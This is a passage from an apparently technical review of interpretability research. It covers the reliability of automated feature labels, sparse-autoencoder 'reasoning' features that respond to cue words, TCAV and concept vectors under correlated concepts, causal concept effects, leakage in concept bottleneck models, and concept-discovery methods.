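| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English, and on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Cyrillic version. Labels from a second labelling model gave almost the same ratio between the scripts. A manual check showed that the labels mostly fit the features' top examples, so these are failures of precision that checking top examples could not have found.

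Karne points out that the comparison with English probably exaggerates the gap, because the study included only features that responded to English and Russian. This selection favored neither Serbian script over the other, so the ratio between them is more reliable. Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so some apparent misses may be features that were active earlier. A more general feature could also have responded instead. Still, changing only the script was enough to stop some features from activating, so they cannot be responding only to the content their labels name.

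The features still seem to track meaning, though more reliably in some forms of writing than in others, so these misses don't reduce the labels to mere correlates. Even at the worst point in the table, the features were active in about 65% of cases. When Karne compared all the features active for an English sentence with those active for its Russian paraphrase, the overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) averaged 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The forms with higher miss rates are probably rarer in training data, which may explain the misses, though Karne did not test this directly.

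### Goodfire's case for neurons

The most optimistic evidence comes from Goodfire. Cammarata, who started the 2023 project at OpenAI, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a current model, around 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The audits behind these estimates are preliminary, and the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what qualifies as a single job.

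In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, backed this up with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They did not rely only on the passages that activate a neuron. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, and grouped its activity into modes according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that clearly dominated. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

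- Given the description, a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, where the comparison was random text.
- Simulated activity, based on the description, recovered 73% of the restorable damage that removing the neuron had caused.
- Working from descriptions, a model could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

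They also respond to the complaint that labels fit only the strongest activations. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%, so a label that ignores weak activity may lose little of importance.

How far this holds for other models is less clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Models in the Gemma 3 family needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, compared with 7.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token. A small average rise in loss might also hide large effects on a few unusual inputs, which could be the ones an overseer cares about.

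*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, praises the work but argues that its value depends on which prompts and documents Goodfire used. People want interpretability to help them anticipate behaviour in new situations, so the post proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that models handle oddly, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. It also suggests that a description of a neuron should tell us more about what the model will do than we would learn by reading the prompt. The BERT and Serbian results give some support to the objection about the choice of text, since in both cases a label looked fine until the texts changed.

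Goodfire's three tests provide different amounts of evidence about what triggers a neuron. Accuracy against random text is the weakest evidence, because the label "2000 and 2001" would pass that test almost perfectly. Writing new text that activates the neuron is better, since it shows that something in the text is enough to make the neuron fire. But a model writing vividly about wolves will probably include snow. To find out whether the wolves or the snow matter, someone has to change one and keep the other, as Karne did with the two alphabets.

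If a neuron simulated from a description repairs the damage caused by removing the real one, the description predicts the neuron's activity when that activity affects the output, but it doesn't have to identify the neuron's role. A description that predicted the activity perfectly would repair all the damage even if nobody knew what the neuron was for. OpenAI gave an example in 2023 of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The description "full stops" would get the same score in either case.

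The tracing of connections is therefore Goodfire's main evidence about roles. A separate study shows that a label based on inputs can leave out a neuron's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. The neuron's automated label doesn't mention the name.

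## Features labelled "reasoning" that respond to particular words

Many language models now work through a problem in writing before they answer, a practice called *chain of thought*, and several research teams have looked for the SAE features behind it. The features they report are more active on text that contains reasoning than on other text, but such text also uses words like "wait", "let's" and "therefore" more often. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features like these respond to the reasoning or to the words. They found none that met their criteria for a reasoning feature.

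### Choosing features by contrast

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team behind the Qwen models, describes *contrastive selection* as one of the two usual ways to find features for a behaviour. Researchers collect examples that clearly show the behaviour and examples that do not, run both sets through the model and its autoencoder, and keep the features whose average activity differs most between the two.

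Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, each 64 tokens long. For every feature, they recorded the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's d, a standardised difference between two averages:

d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the feature's activity varies within the two sets. They ranked the features by d and kept the top 100. In their main experiments, these features were on average 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations more active on reasoning.

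A simple word detector could score just as well. Suppose a feature has activation 1 if a passage contains "wait" and 0 otherwise. If the word appears in 30% of the reasoning passages and 2% of the others, the averages are 0.30 and 0.02, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.34, and d is about 0.83. The ranking would place this feature among the reasoning candidates, because d measures only how activity differs between the two sets, regardless of which difference between the passages is responsible.

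Which features rank highest also depends heavily on the choice of reasoning text. Ma and colleagues used two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions from many fields. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both, but in six comparisons on Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features.

Features labelled "reasoning" may also respond to properties other than particular words, such as whether a solution is finished. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for features that separate high-reward from low-reward solutions. They found some, but 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning block ranked a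 high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. The study is small and rests on single runs, but it suggests that "good reasoning" features may largely detect finished solutions.

### Why a sparsity penalty can keep the word and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. They model an activation during reasoning as

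h = a v + b g

The direction v stands for a recurring cue, such as "wait", which always has the same strength a. The term g is random variation spread evenly over n other directions, with an average squared length of 1, and b scales it. The intuition is that two pieces of reasoning, such as a subtraction and a proof by contradiction, may share little besides a few stock words.

An autoencoder now has to rebuild h from these directions while paying a penalty of λ for each unit of strength it uses. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength can be worked out separately. If the true value along a direction is x, the best strength z minimises

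(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive x, setting the derivative to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. Negative values work the same way with the sign reversed. The penalty therefore shrinks large values by λ/2 and sets small ones to zero.

The cue survives as a − λ/2, however large n is. The variation has a typical size of only b/√n in each direction, so as n grows, more and more of its values fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem states that the expected share of the variation's squared length that the autoencoder recovers is at most

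2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Since φ(u) contains the factor e^(−u²/2), and u² is proportional to n, this share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions increases.

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue and the variation start out equally large, and the penalty subtracts 0.25 from every value. The shares below come from the exact expression in the proof, which is somewhat smaller than the bound.

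| Directions (n) | Typical size in each | Variation recovered | Cue recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 42% | 56% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 15% | 56% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.2% | 56% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 0.04% | 56% |

Some autoencoders have no such penalty and keep only the K largest values. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for these, but the recovered share falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

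The model is highly idealised. Its directions are all at right angles, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions, whereas real dictionaries are usually many times larger. It also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, so it does not describe how training finds them, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The most important assumption is that reasoning has no direction of its own. If every piece of reasoning shared one, the penalty would preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". The theorem explains how the penalty could favour a cue over something diffuse, but whether reasoning is diffuse is an empirical question.

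### Adding the words without the reasoning

To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to be active on reasoning across many subjects and much less active on other text. It also had to stay inactive on ordinary text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active on reworded versions of the same reasoning.

The first experiment tested whether the features responded to particular words or phrases, much as moving the dogs onto snow tested the label "wolf". For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active, inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages, and compared its activity there with its activity on 500 unaltered passages. The simplest version added three tokens, less than 5% of a passage. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest effect, again measured with Cohen's d.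 They called a feature "token-driven" if the effect was at least 0.8, "partially" so if it was 0.5 to 0.8, "weakly" so if it was 0.2 to 0.5, and "context-dependent" if it was smaller.

They did this for 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning text or the ranking method.

| Models | Configurations | Large effect | Any of the three effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation (main experiments) | 14 | 23–66% | 45–90% |
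| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 | 4 | 1–8% | 43–56% |
| Gemma 3, other ranking methods | 2 | 59–65% | 95–96% |

In the main experiments, inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of candidates, including those with weak effects. Counting the best of eight attempts also made it easier for a feature to qualify. The first version of the study, from January 2026, reported 59% to 94% across 20 configurations. Large effects were rare in the Gemma 2 models, so "driven by tokens" would overstate the result for most of their candidates.

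A large d also doesn't mean that the inserted tokens activate a feature as strongly as real reasoning does. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues report a median activation of 26 on ordinary text, 69 with inserted tokens and 144 on reasoning, so the tokens closed only about a third of the gap. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which would mean the tokens closed nearly all of it, but a few very active features probably dominate those averages. The medians better describe a typical candidate in that layer.

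### Keeping the reasoning without the words

The second experiment examined the features that inserted tokens had not activated, up to 20 per configuration. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, received a feature's top tokens and some passages on which it was strongly active, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that fits the pattern. This counted if the feature reached at least half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning passages.
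- Paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages that keep the meaning but avoid the pattern. These counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The search stopped once it had three of each kind, or after ten rounds. In the main experiments it covered 248 features. Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. It also found none among a further 126 features from the other models and ranking methods.

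One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a passage that worked out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7, and also on a step-by-step description of stocking a break room "effectively" and "thoroughly". When Gemini reworded the sticker problem without "I need to" and "initially", the feature was no longer active, although the passage still included the subtraction. This is good evidence that the feature responds to a style of first-person narration, and that its label, "reasoning", describes something that often accompanies that style.

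Other counterexamples are less convincing. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, yet one of the supposedly non-reasoning texts begins "To critique this novel effectively, I need to formulate a structured approach", so a feature that detected planning should activate on it. Another original passage has a writer thinking about which AI developments to discuss, but its paraphrase just reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The paraphrase drops the deliberation, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it. Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the tests and gave the verdicts, so independent judges would make the count of zero more persuasive.

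The criteria are also strict enough to fail a feature that responds partly to "therefore" and partly to the argument around it, although such a feature carries some information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues say their results do not rule out these mixed features, or reasoning spread over many features. If reasoning is as spread out as their theorem assumes, searching individual features would miss it even if the autoencoder's features together represented it well.

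A more basic limitation is that the model was reading existing short passages. Reading someone else's solution does not require solving the problem, so these tests show which features respond to text that contains reasoning. They are weaker evidence of which features a model uses when it has to find an answer itself.

### The case for reasoning features

The researchers who reported reasoning features mostly rely instead on what happens when they change a feature's activity. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of features from runs with chain of thought into runs without it, which made the answer more probable.

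In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) deliberately used particular words to find reasoning features. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with formal solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in the reasoning and seemed to express it. They hypothesized that words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively" mark the moments when the model is uncertain, explores or reconsiders. They scored features by their activity from two tokens before these words to three after, and gave higher scores to features that responded to many of the ten. They then inspected the top 200 candidates by hand and judged 46 to be reasoning features.

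Galichin and colleagues then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it wrote. Six of the seven features in their results table improved accuracy on all three benchmarks. The best raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, but that is only four more of the 30 problems. The gains on MATH-500, from 93.2% to at most 95.4%, are harder to interpret because they had already used that benchmark to pick most of these features from the 46. Most of the 46 had little effect or reduced accuracy slightly.

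Ma and colleagues steered with only three features at one layer of Gemma-3-12B. They summarise the results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates two of them.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 13.6% is probably failing to give usable answers. Steering at this strength seems to have disrupted the output broadly, so the low score is weak evidence about whether the features take part in reasoning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* when they suppressed three of the most active features in a reasoning model. The model's mathematical formatting deteriorated, and suppressing one of the features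 made it write longer, more repetitive text. They conclude that reasoning and formatting are closely coupled, but suppressing any very active feature might do similar damage.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder for one of their models, and none of the 40 features they examined closely in it passed. But they chose candidates with their own ranking, so they may have tested few of the 46.

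Galichin and colleagues' best reply to the objection about words is a comparison with the base model, the version from before reasoning training. A feature that only detected "perhaps" should exist there too. They found none of the 46 features in the base model, and only 4% after they trained its autoencoder further on reasoning text. When they used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared. These figures depend on how similar two directions must be to count as the same feature, but they suggest that reasoning training changed something.

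Training may have given familiar words a new use. The word "wait" could activate a feature that then makes the model go back and check its work. The label "reasoning" would then be wrong about what activates the feature but at least partly right about what the feature does. Ma and colleagues' main experiments test only what activates the features, so they can't rule this out.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* that high activation does not guarantee control over a model's behaviour. They therefore kept features that promote words typical of a strategy and tested which ones produced the strategy itself. For backtracking, where a model notices a mistake and returns to an earlier step, a panel of language models judged that steering succeeded in 69% to 81% of cases. Directly making the typical words more likely succeeded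 in only 29% to 40%. Steering towards a better strategy also corrected some wrong solutions and raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

The feature evidently does more than promote a short list of words. But Fang and colleagues took their features from the last layer, after which the model does little except choose the next token. The feature probably works by promoting a wider and better-balanced set of words, and the model then backtracks because of what it has just written. The feature is therefore useful for steering the model, but successful steering is weak evidence that it represents backtracking, since steering can also work through a feature that only correlates with backtracking.

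The problem may lie partly in how researchers train autoencoders. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, accept the criticism of features that respond to "wait" and try to build better ones. They average the activations over spans of 32 to 512 tokens before training the autoencoder, which dilutes a single "wait" but preserves whatever persists through the passage. After they removed the verbal cues from examples of backtracking, this autoencoder still detected 66% of the examples, while two ordinary token-by-token autoencoders detected less than 5%. The activations therefore contain information about backtracking beyond its usual vocabulary, which the token-level features mostly missed.

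## Concept-based explanations and correlated concepts

Automated labelling starts from a feature and looks for words to describe it. In a *concept-based explanation*, a person instead chooses a concept, such as "striped", and asks how much it matters to a network's predictions. This removes the need to guess a label, but the answer can still be wrong if the concept often occurs with something else that the network uses.

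### Testing with concept vectors

The best-known method is TCAV, or "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras. We train a linear probe to distinguish the network's activations on pictures of striped things from those on random pictures. The *concept vector* v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the striped pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough to train the probe.

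Now take a picture x of a zebra, with activation a(x), and let h be the network's score for "zebra". TCAV measures how h responds to a tiny step along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

This is a directional derivative. If it is positive, a slightly more "striped" activation raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this happens:

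TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Any set of pictures produces a vector, and any vector has a score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. The published code instead compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras, and the test correctly excluded this result.

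In an early test of TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different rate of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. People who judged the same question from heat maps of important pixels were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

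However, the score depends only on the sign of S(x). If the rest of the network is a single linear layer with weights w, S(x) equals w · v for every picture, so the score is 1 if w · v is positive, even if it is tiny.

### Red and green bars

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to report the orientation of bars in noisy images. The bars were horizontal or vertical and red or green. Colour was independent of orientation and irrelevant to the task, and the network got every test image right. Its activations still carried information about colour, so they could train a colour vector. In two of the three layers, TCAV rated colour as a "significant" influence on the answer, although the derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation.

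In a toy version, an activation consists of two numbers, o and c, where o is +1 for a vertical bar and −1 for a horizontal one, and c is +1 for green and −1 for red. The network's output is o. If the colour vector points exactly along c, the derivative of the output along that vector is zero. If the vector tilts by one degree towards o, the derivative is about 0.017 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. The significance test checks whether the tilt is consistent, so an effect far too small to matter can pass.

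Schrouff and colleagues replaced the derivative with a measure of how much the output changes between a baseline activation and the real one. For the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline at which the network is undecided, their score works out as

cos²θ · (p − 0.5)

Here θ is the angle between the concept vector and the network's weights, and p is the predicted probability. In the toy network, a one-degree tilt now gives a score below 0.0002. In their experiment, colour was no longer significant.

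This helps with small accidental tilts, but correlation can produce large ones. Suppose that 90% of the vertical bars are green and 90% of the horizontal bars are red. A common way to find a concept vector is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. In the toy network, the average of o is 0.8 for green images and −0.8 for red ones, so the "colour" vector points along (0.8, 1), about 39 degrees away from colour. The derivative along this vector is 0.62, even though the network ignores colour. A trained probe may tilt less, because its training data include red vertical bars, which help separate colour from orientation, but training does little to prevent the tilt if orientation helps predict colour.

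One remedy, recommended in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), is to train the vector on images from a single class. If all the images show horizontal bars, o is the same for red and green, so the tilt disappears. This requires enough examples of both colours within the class, and it doesn't correct for other concepts that correlate with colour there.

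### Vectors that point the same way

Concepts can also be correlated with each other. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining Explainability*, using artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes. In one version of the data, every combination of colour, shape and pattern was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version but pointed in somewhat similar directions in the second. When all triangles were red and no other shape was, the two vectors became almost the same.

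Nicolson and colleagues then looked at the class "striped triangles", which depends only on pattern and shape. With balanced data, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score. Yet the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so they think the network is unlikely to have used colour.

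They are probably right, but perfect accuracy is only indirect evidence. Because red always indicated a triangle in this version, a network could treat red as slight extra evidence for "triangle" without ever making a mistake. Changing only the triangles' color would show whether color affects the output.

A concept vector may also include what the concept rules out. No shape can be both red and blue, and Nicolson and colleagues found that the vectors for such colours tended to point away from each other, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green". The vector also depends on the contrasting examples. For a skin-cancer classifier, vectors for medical concepts were right only 50% to 65% of the time when the contrasting examples were random images. Using images that doctors had marked as lacking the concept raised this to between 60% and 75%, but the vectors then made a slightly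 different distinction, between images with the concept and images marked as lacking it.

Language models have similar overlaps. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts from stories that illustrate each concept and its opposite. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the vectors for warmth (as opposed to coldness) and empathy (as opposed to indifference) had a cosine similarity of 0.943. The median similarity between warmth and the other concepts was 0.163. Warmth and empathy are close in meaning, so the overlap isn't an error. But someone who steers the model towards "warmth" also steers it towards "empathy", and can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

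### Changing only the concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed to change the concept in the input and leave the activations alone. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier f that receives an image I, the *causal concept effect* is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept and leaves everything else as it was. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that don't, and these usually differ in other ways too.

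Bars make the calculation easy, since a program can draw each one again in the other colour. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to report orientation from data with different amounts of correlation. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red, the network still learned to ignore colour, and repainting a bar did not change its prediction. The causal effect was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible. Other mixtures gave these results:

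| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal effect | Difference without "do" | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The score can therefore be 1 both for a network that doesn't use colour and for one whose output changes by 0.58 when the colour changes. The 0.21 in the top row is about what we would expect from a network that uses only orientation, because 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with only 40% of the green ones.

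The causal effect is an average, so it can miss a concept that the network uses. If green raised the output for thick bars and lowered it equally for thin ones, the effect would be zero even though the network used colour every time. The causal effect also relates the input to the output without locating anything inside the network, so it can show that a concept affects the output but not that a particular neuron or direction responds to it.

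The main practical difficulty is making the pairs. To measure how being male affects a "doctor" classifier, we would need to replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and the same position. Pairing texts is no easier. Changing "she" to "he" in "She is a lawyer" changes little else, but changing "lawyer" to "painter" also changes the person's likely education, income and place of work.

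Goyal and colleagues used an image generator that takes the concept as an input, so it can draw the same scene with and without it. When the generator produced both images from scratch, the estimated effects were close to the true ones. The estimate was 0.59 against a true value of 0.58 for the 99%/1% bars, and 0.65 against 0.69 for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an added object. When the generator altered real test images, the estimate was only about half the true effect. The generator also learns from correlated data, so it may draw a car along with a requested bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking the generator on a concept that must matter and on one that cannot, but they warn that passing both checks does not prove an estimate correct.

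### Models that must use named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to avoid the problem. One part of the network predicts values for a list of named concepts from the input, and another part predicts the answer from those values. A bird classifier, for example, might have to predict whether the wings are black before it predicts the species. Users can correct a concept's value and see the answer change. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

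The named values can carry more than their names suggest, which researchers call *leakage*. Let Cᵢ be the true label for a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's internal value for it and Y the answer to predict. Leakage about the answer occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A value can similarly leak information about other concepts. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model hides the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit because the team helps it to predict "male". The unit could still be accurate about who is young.

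*GlanceNets* (2022) describes a well-known test that uses handwritten digits. Researchers train a model with two units, one for "this is a 4" and one for "this is a 5". They then remove every 4 and 5 from the data and train a classifier to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two units. The correct value of both concepts is now "no" for every image, so if the units passed on only those values, the classifier's accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance. Any higher accuracy means leakage. Leakage can happen because the units give degrees rather than a yes or no. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "4" unit might give 0.1 for the 9 and 0.001 for the 0.

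*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of such graded ("soft") values. Rounding each value to yes or no (a "hard" value) can prevent this. In the digit test, correctly rounded values would be "no" for every image and would reveal nothing about whether the digit was odd or even. But rounding doesn't always remove all leakage, because ten yes-or-no units can still form 1,024 patterns. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. It also found that making the units uncorrelated does not fully prevent leakage.

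Other work tries to remove the extra information through training, or at least to detect it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on the idea that a good representation of a concept should contain all the information about that concept and nothing else. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. It also notes that when a user corrects a concept in a leaky model, accuracy may fall because the correction erases the hidden information.

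*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. One popular type of bottleneck model leaked strongly, while the new model showed no sign of leakage.

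Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If nobody included "scales", a model limited to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. On this view, leaking extra information is acceptable as long as the model stays accurate and responds properly when people correct its concepts, and training can encourage this. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions.

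The case for usefulness is good, but the last point seems too strong. A model that uses only rounded concept values may be less accurate, but its answers depend only on the listed values. In a leaky model, every listed value can be right while the answer depends on something that isn't listed. However, rounding cannot guarantee that a unit responds to the right thing. Earlier studies that Espinosa Zarlenga reviews found that units could predict a concept accurately while relying partly on features unrelated to it, so a "black wings" unit could be accurate and still be triggered by something that correlates with black wings.

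### Comparing concepts together

Most recent work on concept vectors tries to account for correlations instead of testing one concept at a time. *ConceptBasis* (2026) observes that a direction for "airplane" found from example images also captures sky. It estimates all the directions in one regression, so that the "airplane" direction reflects only what "sky" and the other labelled concepts do not explain.

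*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to audits of medical classifiers. The method divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts on a list, the outcome the model should predict, and a remainder that nothing on the list explains. It first finds the combination of concepts that varies most closely with some direction in the activations, removes it, and repeats the search on what is left. Within each combination, the concept with the largest weight gets all the variation it can explain, and the next gets only what remains.

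ICON was tested on a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a microscope lens artefact, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on the lens. The classifier was then audited on images in which the lens became increasingly common among melanomas. ICON consistently gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, but the share from an ordinary linear probe rose with the correlation, up to 12%. In models that had learned to use the lens as a shortcut, ICON's figure for the lens rose with the strength of the shortcut, reaching 43%.

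Rane and colleagues ran a more realistic test on two brain-scan models. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex. When they retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. The other model predicted age. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, but a statistical test that controlled for age and the other tested concepts found no significant dependence on employment. Consistent with that result, ICON had given employment almost no weight.

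In these results, ICON clearly improves on testing concepts separately. But the data cannot determine how to divide variation that two concepts share, so ICON uses a rule that favours the stronger one. This reduces false alarms but could hide a weaker concept that the model uses. Concepts that nobody listed appear only as part of the unexplained remainder, which was about 22% for the age model's prediction. Because ICON only observes the model, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

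### Searching for concepts by their effect

Another approach is to start from behaviour and look for whatever changes it. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, compare ordinary concept discovery to noticing that sunburn is common when ice cream sells well. Hot weather causes both, so banning ice cream would not prevent sunburn. Their method searches for directions in a text classifier's activations and rewards those whose removal changes the prediction.

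For a BERT model that classified film reviews, removing one of the new concepts changed how accurately the set reproduced the model's predictions by 9.5 percentage points on average. For principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, the average change was 0.02 points. Yet the principal components together reproduced 97% of the model's predictions, slightly more than the new concepts did. A set of concepts can evidently reproduce a model's predictions very well even if removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

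The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which was trained to optimise the quantity it was scored on. Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to pick the words that caused each prediction, and the new method's concepts gave these words about twice the importance that an older method did. This shows that the concepts agree with what readers expect to matter, which may differ from what drives the model's predictions.

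Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, look for concepts that must change for a model's behaviour to change. Suppose a language model predicts from short biographies whether each person earns six figures. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its prediction for accountants depends on gender. The method groups inputs by the model's behaviour and learns a few internal dimensions that predict the group. It also requires that, for each pair of groups, some examples differ along only one dimension. Moving from lawyers to painters should then change "occupation", and moving between male and female accountants should change "gender".

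On real biographies run through Llama-3.1-8B, the learned dimensions separated gender from occupation with a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without the one-dimension requirement, the score was 0.05, although the dimensions still predicted behaviour well. The two most predictive SAE features scored at most 0.49. The researchers had simulated the yes-or-no behaviour from gender and occupation, so the result shows that the method can recover these factors from the activations, not that Llama uses them when it judges incomes.

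They also applied the method to Llama's real refusals and found two dimensions, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. Here nobody knows the true factors, and nobody can check the assumption that a single dimension separates the groups. A direction found through its connection with behaviour still needs a label, and they chose these labels by looking at where harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts fell on a plot.

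## Testing whether a labelled feature does what its label says

A network can carry information that doesn't affect its answers. To find out whether a labelled feature affects them, and whether it does so in the way its label suggests, researchers have to change the feature's activity and observe what happens to the answers.

### Information a network encodes and information it uses

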